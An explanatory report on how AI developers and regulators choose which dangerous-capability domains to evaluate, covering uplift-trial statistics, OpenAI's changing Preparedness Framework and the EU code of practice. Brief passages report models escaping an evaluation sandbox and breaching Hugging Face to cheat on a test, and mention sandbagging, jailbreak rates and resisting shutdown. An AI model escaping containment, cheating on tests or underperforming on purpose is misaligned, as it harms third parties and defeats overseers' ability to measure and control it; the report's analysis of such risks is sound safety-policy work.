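# How AI dangerous-capability evaluations choose physical domains, and how overlooked ones come to light

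## How dangerous-capability evaluations work

Developers of large AI models, and some governments, test new models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. These tests, usually called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model could help a person cause such harm, for instance by making a biological weapon easier to obtain, or could cause it on its own, for instance by breaking into computer networks unprompted. Each test belongs to a domain, meaning a field of knowledge or activity. The public lists of domains are short and consist mostly of biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

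The approach took its present form in May 2023, when researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a few nonprofit institutes proposed a common framework. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) summarised it. Developers were to find out what a model can do that would threaten security, exert influence or evade oversight, and separately how inclined it is to use those abilities for harm, which researchers call a question of alignment. The framework's rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or its alignment fails. Shevlane listed cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, designing or acquiring weapons, and running other AI systems as examples of abilities to look for. Three years later, the companies' lists are still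 similar to this one.

### From threat model to safeguard

An evaluation begins with a threat model, a description of who could cause which harm and by what general path. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual sequence. A developer first picks broad risk domains, then works with specialists to turn each one into threat scenarios, based on historical cases and guesses about what future models will be able to do. These scenarios determine the tests. Before testing, the developer also sets a threshold, a level of ability at which the risk would be intolerable without further protection. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with only a basic technical background significant help in making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

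A developer's frontier safety framework is its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Some frameworks prescribe particular safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Others call for a second assessment, with the safeguards in place, before the developer decides whether to release the model. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released two models with what it described as its strongest safeguards so far. According to the company's ratings, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models reached its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity and its lower "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. Astra, the stronger of the two, also reached High in AI self-improvement.

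How much testing a model needs depends on how close it might be to a threshold. For a model that is plainly behind the leaders, the Frontier Model Forum describes a quick comparison with an older model that the developer already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower, the developer can usually stop testing. For a stronger model, the developer tests specific bottlenecks. For example, if specialists believe that novices fail mostly because they lack practical laboratory skill, the test measures whether the model supplies that skill. If no bottleneck seems to prevent the harm, the developer can simulate a long stretch of the whole scenario, using harmless stand-ins, and measure how far people get with and without the model.

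*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. It compares what an actor needs (money, materials, trained staff) to the rungs of a ladder. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has most of the rungs, a novice has few, and a model adds some. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung, but the actor still needs centrifuges. The same model can therefore matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another, so a test that doesn't specify an actor is hard to interpret.

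Every later step in the sequence depends on the threat model, so a harm left out of it gets no scenario, test, threshold or safeguard. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat this as a limit that more thorough testing of the listed capabilities cannot remove. They argue that models learn from a far wider range of material than any person does, and so may be good at things that no evaluator thought to check.

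### Benchmarks, red teams, agents and trials

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A developer can run one quickly and repeat it on every new model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, common benchmarks in April 2025 included LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and computer security. A good score shows that the model has knowledge, but not that a person could do anything with it.

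Expert red teaming is less structured than a fixed list of questions. Specialists, or sometimes other programs, probe the model for harmful behaviour or capability and change their approach as they go, so they can follow up an odd answer. But Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the exercise commonly ends as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Red-team reports also rarely compare what a person got from the model with what the same person could have found through an ordinary web search.

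Evaluators can test a model on work done entirely on computers by giving it a task and tools and letting it act. These agent tasks suit cybersecurity best. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can finish alone had been doubling every few months. These tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

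A human uplift trial is the slowest and most expensive of the four options, and the only one that directly measures what people achieve. Researchers assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the results. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone with their usual tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition is needed because participants may just copy the model's answers, in which case the trial measures the model's ability rather than the collaboration.

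A pass on any of these tests is firmer evidence than a failure, because a pass shows that the model can do at least that task, while a model that fails may have been able to do it if the evaluators had prompted it better. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from cybersecurity. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A model might also underperform on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging.

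### What a model can do and what it refuses to do

Released models have safeguards. They are trained to decline certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen the conversation. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but refused. The difference matters because users could draw on an existing ability if a safeguard fails or someone finds a way around it (a "jailbreak").

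Evaluators separate a model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards by testing versions with the safeguards removed. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received several variants of one underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards, one with the outer classifiers switched off, and others with full production protection. It found mixed changes in ability from earlier models, with no distinct jump. Its most consequential finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity benchmark, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The fully protected versions had refused throughout, so testing only the product would have missed the weakness.

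The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, includes chemical and biological benchmarks that measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The rates are 1.4% in chemistry and 2.9% in biology for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates compare the models' safeguards, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of how much each model knows about chemistry.

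### Uplift, and what it costs to measure

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Write p₁ for the success rate of people who have the model and p₀ for the rate of people who do not. There are two common ways to compare them:

- difference: p₁ − p₀
- ratio: U = p₁ / p₀

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio, which they define more broadly as performance with the model divided by performance without it, so that it also works for scores and speeds. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds unaided but somebody succeeds with the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The researchers propose treating that result as a flag that the model provides a wholly new capability.

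In a harmless, invented example, a researcher recruits 100 people who have never repaired a bicycle and gives each of them a broken one, a set of tools and a web browser. Fifty of them, chosen at random, also get an AI model. Of the 50 people without the model, 15 (30%) fix their bicycle, compared with 24 (48%) of those with it. The difference is 18 percentage points and the ratio is 1.6.

That looks like a substantial effect. With groups of this size, however, chance alone can move the result a long way. The standard approximation for a 95% interval around the difference is

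(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₀(1 − p₀)/50 ]

and here it runs from about −1 to 37 points. The same data are compatible with a model that is no use at all and with one that more than doubles the success rate. A press release could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", and a reader could easily take this to mean that the model is harmless, which the experiment did not show. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers in this position to run an equivalence test instead, which supports a claim of safety only if the whole plausible range lies below a limit fixed beforehand. The bicycle trial would fail any such test with a limit under about 35 points.

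More participants would narrow the interval, but slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. Quadrupling each group to 200 people would halve the width, giving an interval of roughly 9 to 27 points. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time, because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. For an effect the size of the bicycle example, that requires around 185 people per group. A trial with the original 50 per group would detect it a little under half the time.

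The smallest worrying effect they suggest, as an example, is a ratio of 5. A fivefold gain is possible only on a hard task, because where 30% of people succeed unaided, the ratio can't exceed 3.3. But successes on hard tasks are rare, so even an effect this large takes a big trial to detect. If 2% succeed alone and 10% succeed with the model, the trial needs about 225 people in each group. This example also shows why it is good to report both the ratio and the difference, since the fivefold gain looks enormous but is an increase of only 8 percentage points.

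Real trials have been much smaller than this. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks, eight concerning biological, chemical or related weapons and one concerning cybersecurity. One evaluation, with 100 participants in groups of 25, found a ratio of 1.15, which was not significant. Another used 15 teams and found a ratio of 0.94. One of Anthropic's had eight people per condition, and several reports did not give a sample size. Anthropic did find significant ratios of 2.1 and 2.5 on written plans for two of its models. Most of these studies scored answers on a scale instead of counting successes, so the bicycle arithmetic applies only loosely.

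A trial with two groups of 185 needs 370 people to test one task with one kind of participant and one model. Testing a single task in each of ten domains would take 3,700 volunteers, and each domain contains many tasks. CSIS also proposes comparing novices, experts, organisations and states, each of which has a different starting point. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, by which time a newer model is out. Nobody can test every field of knowledge this way, so someone has to choose which fields to test.

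Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute a safe task and hope that success on it predicts success on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues sketch a way to test whether it does. They would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering features such as complexity, required expertise and fields of knowledge, and use these to compute how similar two tasks are. Evaluators would then trust a stand-in only within the range of similarity where stand-ins have predicted well. The full protocol also requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was meant to avoid, so they get around this by validating first on pairs of tasks that are similar but distinct. It is not yet known how far such results carry over to the dangerous task, and they present the scheme as an illustration whose details need testing.

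One proposal for cutting costs is to use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and save human trials for spot checks. This could work well in biology. It offers little to a field where nobody has run a trial, because there are no results to fit the estimate to, so the savings go to the domains that evaluators chose early.

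### The domains on the public lists

According to the Frontier Model Forum, evaluations across the field as of April 2025 covered CBRN weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, and some developers also tested whether models deceive people or undermine human control. The newest of the company documents is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release. It covers three Tracked Categories, which are areas that OpenAI measures at each covered release. A capability must meet published criteria to become a Tracked Category. The British institute evaluates more than weapons and hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's outside evaluations of alignment and of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

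| Organisation | Domains publicly described | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity; biology; chemistry; alignment; monitorability | CSIS, 2026; OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, with published trials mainly in biology | 2025 documents cited by Vaccaro and colleagues |
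| Google DeepMind | CBRN questions; high-impact cyberattacks | Documents cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025 |

The rows for Anthropic and Google DeepMind show particular commitments and tests from 2025 or earlier, not either company's complete current list. The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS urges CAISI to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services and the national laboratories to develop separate test protocols for different kinds of actors.

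Gray Swan, which has no model of its own in the table, categorises risks differently from OpenAI. Its tracker treats chemical risks, biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as catastrophic, and security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias as general risks. OpenAI's three categories do not include manipulation. OpenAI gives its newest models their most serious rating in cybersecurity, which has no catastrophic category of its own in Gray Swan's tracker. These differences suggest that the evidence does not settle which risks belong on the list.

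### Three kinds of gap

A coverage gap is a possible harm that an evaluation does not test for. The simplest case is an unlisted domain. For example, OpenAI's rating categories for GPT-6.2 leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, though both are part of the industry's standard CBRN grouping. The omission may be deliberate, since a developer can judge that physical barriers matter more than knowledge. CSIS makes roughly that argument about nuclear weapons and ordinary users.

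A domain can also be listed without being visibly tested. OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as one category, but in the GPT-6.2 card, the headings for the tests that decide a rating mention only biological capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, has eight test headings under "Biological and Chemical", and none mentions chemistry. Medicinal chemistry appears in that document among the evaluations of beneficial uses. Headings are weak evidence, since a test with a neutral title may well contain chemical questions, but the shared label makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether chemistry was tested.

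A proxy evaluation tests a model in one area and uses the result as evidence about another. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test in which a model invents new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI calls the test a "useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity, which it says could lead to threat-relevant research that is "hard to anticipate". The test is an attempt to account for harms nobody has listed, but a good score would not show whether inventiveness in computational biology carries over to other sciences.

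All three descriptions apply to the public record, which is deliberately incomplete. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that much red teaming is done in private and reported in only a few lines of a system card. Barnett and Thiergart add that information about what the most capable states could do is classified, and a government that tests models against such information has good reason to keep the tests secret too. So when a domain appears in no published evaluation, outsiders can conclude only that no test of it has been made public.

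## How OpenAI decides which capabilities to track

Developers keep many of their tests private, but some publish how they choose what to test. OpenAI has done so in more than one version since 2023, giving reasons each time, so readers can follow how it added, split and removed entries on its list. The list is part of a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI said it was setting up a dedicated team, also called Preparedness, to do the research and monitoring that the policy would need. It released the first version of the framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023.

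### The 2023 list and its tripwires

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and do AI research with little human help. Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below.

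OpenAI gave three reasons for dividing risk by subject. Testers can reveal more of what a model can do in a field by adapting it to that field, through extra training or tailored prompts, which brings the test closer to the worst case. Specialists can design the tests for the fields they know. And the company can put safeguards on one field without restricting the whole model. The division also made the rules stricter, because a high score in any one category was enough to trigger OpenAI's commitments.

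OpenAI also acknowledged that the categories overlap, and that it had grouped some risks for "operational efficiencies" and because it wanted a "relatively compact set". These reasons explain why a company would want categories, but not why OpenAI chose these four. It explained that choice in a single sentence, saying that the four came from an effort to find the minimal set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

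The tripwire idea is that if every route to catastrophe passes through at least one of four abilities, a developer can watch those abilities and detect a harm that nobody listed. This is fairly convincing for autonomy, since many different disasters would require a model that can act for a long time without help. It is less convincing for CBRN, which is a group of weapons and not a general ability, so a CBRN test might miss dangerous knowledge in another physical science. The set also covers only the scenarios that people at OpenAI imagined.

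OpenAI called its list of tracked risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. The Preparedness team was to run this search by following new research and watching for misuse of released models. If it found a risk that belonged on the list, it would write up the case with the evidence for and against. The case would go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, and then to OpenAI's leadership for a decision, which the board could overrule. The team also had to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board.

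In 2023, someone at OpenAI had a job that included noticing risk domains that OpenAI had missed. The search methods were modest, since a team that reads published research and monitors misuse will mostly find harms that somebody else has already noticed or attempted.

### Five criteria for a Tracked Category

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. In it the company counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI drew partly from a similar framework by Meta:

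1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path by which the most advanced AI would enable a severe harm in this area.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. Net new: without such AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors, using tools of roughly 2021.
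5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

The criteria for plausibility and severity overlap a good deal. Both require a threat model, so OpenAI can't consider tracking a harm until somebody has thought of it and worked out how it could happen.

A harm that states could already cause in 2021 still counts as "net new" if AI would put it within reach of a small group or make it much cheaper. Comparing every model with the same 2021 baseline also captures the combined effect of small improvements. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, those improvements could add up to a large danger without any single model looking like much of a change.

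The fifth criterion excludes damage that builds up slowly and can be repaired, even if it totals hundreds of billions of dollars. The severity bar, which is set at "thousands" of people killed or injured or enormous economic damage, excludes much more. Even an attack that killed 300 people would not meet it unless it also injured many others or did economic damage on that scale. OpenAI says that its other safety measures cover lesser harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

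Three areas met the criteria: biology and chemistry together, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also cut the four levels to two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, High again means meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI uses biological tests to assess both biological and chemical capability. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them while it is still in development.

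### What became of the search

An appendix to version 2 contains a change log with twelve entries, including the removal of persuasion, the new status of nuclear risks and the end of the "low" and "medium" labels. One entry records that OpenAI was giving less priority to safety drills, the emergency rehearsals that the 2023 version had recommended at least once a year. No entry mentions the search for unknown unknowns, and the phrase does not appear anywhere in the document. OpenAI presents the log only as a list of key changes, but the search had been one of the framework's five main elements, whereas the safety drills had been a detail of its governance section.

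OpenAI has kept parts of the search under other names. It describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. It reviews the Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and reviews the whole framework at least once a year. But the policy no longer gives a named team the duty to look for new categories, requires the monthly report, or acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete. The introduction now starts from the belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. That is compatible with the 2023 view, since a limited number may be larger than three, but the emphasis is very different. OpenAI's staff may well have kept looking for new categories after April 2025, though the published policy no longer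 commits them to doing so.

### Nuclear weapons and persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats as part of CBRN. In 2025 it moved them to a new class, Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria. It argued that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive classified expertise, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get. It also argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

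If the physical barriers are as high as OpenAI believes, a model adds little risk, but if OpenAI's staff cannot study the subject adequately, they do not know how much risk it adds. OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear capability fails, though it is very unlikely to be severity. Secrecy makes the risk hard to measure, and the physical barriers make it doubtful that AI creates a path to nuclear harm at all. Both obstacles existed in 2023, when OpenAI's tracked list included nuclear threats, so new facts about nuclear weapons do not explain why OpenAI removed them from the list.

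OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and it tests whether they do. These tests measure whether the safeguard works, but not what information about building weapons the model contains. OpenAI promises further research on that information and consultation with US national security officials, who are among the few people able to check it.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. In 2023 it had described the critical level of persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and had called this a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and interfering with democracy. In 2025 it wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions. According to its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness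 Framework* (2025), OpenAI now handles persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A manipulated election may be serious without directly causing any of these. OpenAI did not cite difficulty of measurement as a reason for not tracking persuasion, and it said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. Persuasion therefore illustrates how harm to political institutions ranks low under these criteria, whether or not anyone can test for it.

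OpenAI was more flexible about AI self-improvement, which it separated from the old autonomy category and kept on the tracked list. It describes the danger as a rapid acceleration of AI research that is hard to track and has "hard-to-predict" harmful consequences. The link from this to thousands of deaths is looser than the definition seems to require. The criteria leave room for judgement, which OpenAI used to keep self-improvement but not persuasion. Keeping self-improvement can reasonably be defended, because an acceleration that outran human oversight would make every other risk harder to control. But a similar argument could be made for persuasion, since a government manipulated by a model would also be worse at controlling other risks.

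### Fields that nobody has built a test for

The "measurable" criterion may be circular. OpenAI will not track a field it cannot measure, and few people have a reason to build a test for a field that OpenAI does not track.

The criterion's literal wording is milder than that. It requires only that OpenAI "can construct or adopt" a suitable test, so the test need not exist yet. In the announcement, however, OpenAI described the Tracked Categories as established areas where it has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A field without a test does not fit that description and would be left out until somebody had built and refined one. Even the literal wording is demanding, because the test's results must correspond closely to the potential for harm. Checking that takes threat models and specialists, and sometimes a large human trial of a kind that few organisations have run even in biology.

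Research Categories partly address the objection that OpenAI's criterion for tracking excludes risks it cannot yet measure. When OpenAI puts a capability in this class, it commits to developing the threat model, investing in better measurement and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework. This meets the objection for risks that someone at OpenAI has noticed, because people can work on the capability until it is ready for tracking.

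It is less help with a risk that nobody at the company has noticed, because a capability has to be identified before it can go on the research list. The five entries that OpenAI chose in 2025 reflect this:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
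- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

The first four concern what a model might do on its own. Only the last is a physical domain, and it was already on the 2023 list, so the 2025 revision added no new physical domain at either level.

OpenAI also commits to less for its research categories. It sets no High or Critical thresholds for them and does not promise to measure them at each release. Several of the planned responses apply only in connection with a Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against a model acting harmfully by itself if that model reaches High in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a research category can become a Tracked Category, and OpenAI lists this as the potential response for autonomous replication. But the system card for GPT-6.2, published nineteen months after the framework,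 still covered the same three Tracked Categories.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI has good reason to keep the tracked list short, even if that means leaving something out, because each additional category would need extensive, repeated testing. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "go deep" in each category and test for the worst possible cases. Under the 2025 rules, that means testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools. OpenAI runs automated tests before every covered release, and it says it now releases models more often. Some results also call for what it terms a deep dive, which may involve expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

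A good test of weapons-relevant biology also depends on specialists who understand both the science and how attempts to misuse it tend to fail. If OpenAI spread its budget for such specialists over fifteen fields instead of three, it would probably get fifteen shallow tests. A shallow test can do harm, because managers may be reassured by a low score.

Another argument is that crossing a threshold can delay a release or halt development, so a category with a poor test would stop some harmless models. Staff who had seen several false alarms might also start to take all alarms less seriously. OpenAI does not make this argument explicitly, but it follows from the serious consequences its rules attach to a high score.

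Events in 2026 gave the approach some support. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. A domain on the short list had become dangerous, and a threshold written in advance gave the company a reason to act. This is not much evidence that the list is complete, though, because OpenAI can only see a model cross a threshold in a field where it has set one.

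These arguments are reasons to track few categories, because tracking is expensive, but not reasons to stop looking for new ones. A small team that reads widely and reports once a month costs far less than a laboratory study. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would study a few categories in depth and rely on the search to find what they missed. The case for a short list was stronger when the policy included that search.

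### A second framework for legal purposes

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the accompanying announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

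The legal framework has a much lower threshold. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The attack with 300 deaths that fell short of the Preparedness Framework's definition would qualify. The legal framework's categories are also broader and restore much of the 2023 list.

| December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for legal purposes |
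|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category | Cyber offence, with three tiers |
| Chemical and biological threats (within CBRN) | Tracked Category | Within CBRN, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological threats (within CBRN) | Research Category | Within CBRN, but the tiers name only biological and chemical threats |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Harmful manipulation, with no tiers yet |
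| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and replication in research | Loss of control, with three tiers, mostly exploratory |

OpenAI put the domains back on its list without fully restoring the tests for them. For nuclear weapons, it repeats its 2025 reasoning almost word for word. On manipulation, it calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing before it. It estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the upper two tiers closely match the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. So a law or code can put a domain on a company's list fairly quickly, but the company may still have no test for it.

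OpenAI says in the same document that it has a variety of structured processes for identifying risks. It then describes the same consultation of internal research and outside experts as in 2025, with the European Commission added. The rules for changing the framework are firmer than before. OpenAI must reassess it at least every twelve months, taking into account new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry, and must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. If the publication rule had applied to the Preparedness Framework in 2025, OpenAI would have had to explain why it dropped the search for unknown unknowns, provided it considered that change material.

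### The rewrite and the dispute over the team

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which dated from 2025. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite of the framework was under way, though OpenAI's post more cautiously promised to "evolve" it.

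The changes OpenAI described concern the period before release, when a capable model can already do damage from inside the company. They have little to do with the choice of domains, and a developer could make all of them while still tracking the same three categories. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of models during training and testing with tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. It estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It has also isolated risky workloads from the internet more strictly.

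Meanwhile, it had become unclear who was doing the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior people are responsible for particular subjects, but they dispute whether the team still exists.

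The agreed part matters more for unlisted risks. The three areas the spokesperson named are the three Tracked Categories. In 2023 the Preparedness team was responsible for those categories and for any risks outside them. Constantin concludes that no single team now looks at all the risks together. That may be too strong, since the leaders share a manager who could ask them to look further, but in its response OpenAI doesn't assign anyone the risks that fall between or beyond their subjects.

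OpenAI has continued to publish parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, sets out early guidelines for written, evidence-based safety arguments that OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce before they continue a major training run. OpenAI said there that it was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage, from contained research through internal use to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its September announcement rating Astra Critical still linked to the April 2025 version.

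## How the European Union's code defines the risks to assess

OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework to meet two sets of rules, one Californian and one European, so outsiders partly determined which risks it lists. The European rules come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can do this. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess and requires signatories to look for others.

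### Who has to follow the code

The AI Act binds every company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but the code binds only the companies that sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider that doesn't sign has to comply with the Act in some other way. Even for a provider that signs, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's text.

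The chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. A harm that older and weaker models could cause just as easily would probably fall outside the definition, however serious it was.

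### The four required risks

Every signatory has to assess these "specified" risks:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

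These definitions set no minimum number of deaths. Signatories also have less freedom than OpenAI has under its own criteria, because they cannot drop any of the four risks. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's governance framework sets no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

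The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art". This standard is demanding in a field with many good tests, but a signatory could meet it with a fairly poor test in a field that has hardly any good ones.

### How signatories must look for other risks

The signatory first lists risks that could come from its model and might be systemic, based on five types of harm: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The code also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon". Several are familiar topics in AI policy, such as privacy, discrimination and democratic processes. Others, including major accidents, the environment, economic security and "non-human welfare", appear on none of the developers' lists described so far.

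While compiling the list, the signatory has to take three sources of information into account. One is general research that isn't tied to any particular model. The code suggests eight methods for this:

- web searches
- literature reviews
- market analyses
- reviews of training data
- studies of past incidents
- forecasts
- interviews or panels with experts
- interviews, surveys or consultations with the public

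These are only suggestions, and the signatory decides how broad and deep the research should be, so one company could convene specialists from fields it has never tested while another runs some web searches.

The signatory must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including what it has learned from monitoring released models and from serious incidents and near misses. Finally, it must consider any relevant information communicated by the Commission's AI Office, the Act's panel of independent scientists, or initiatives that the AI Office endorses, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. The AI Office can therefore raise a new field without rewriting the code. If it published a warning about one, signatories would have to consider it, though they could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

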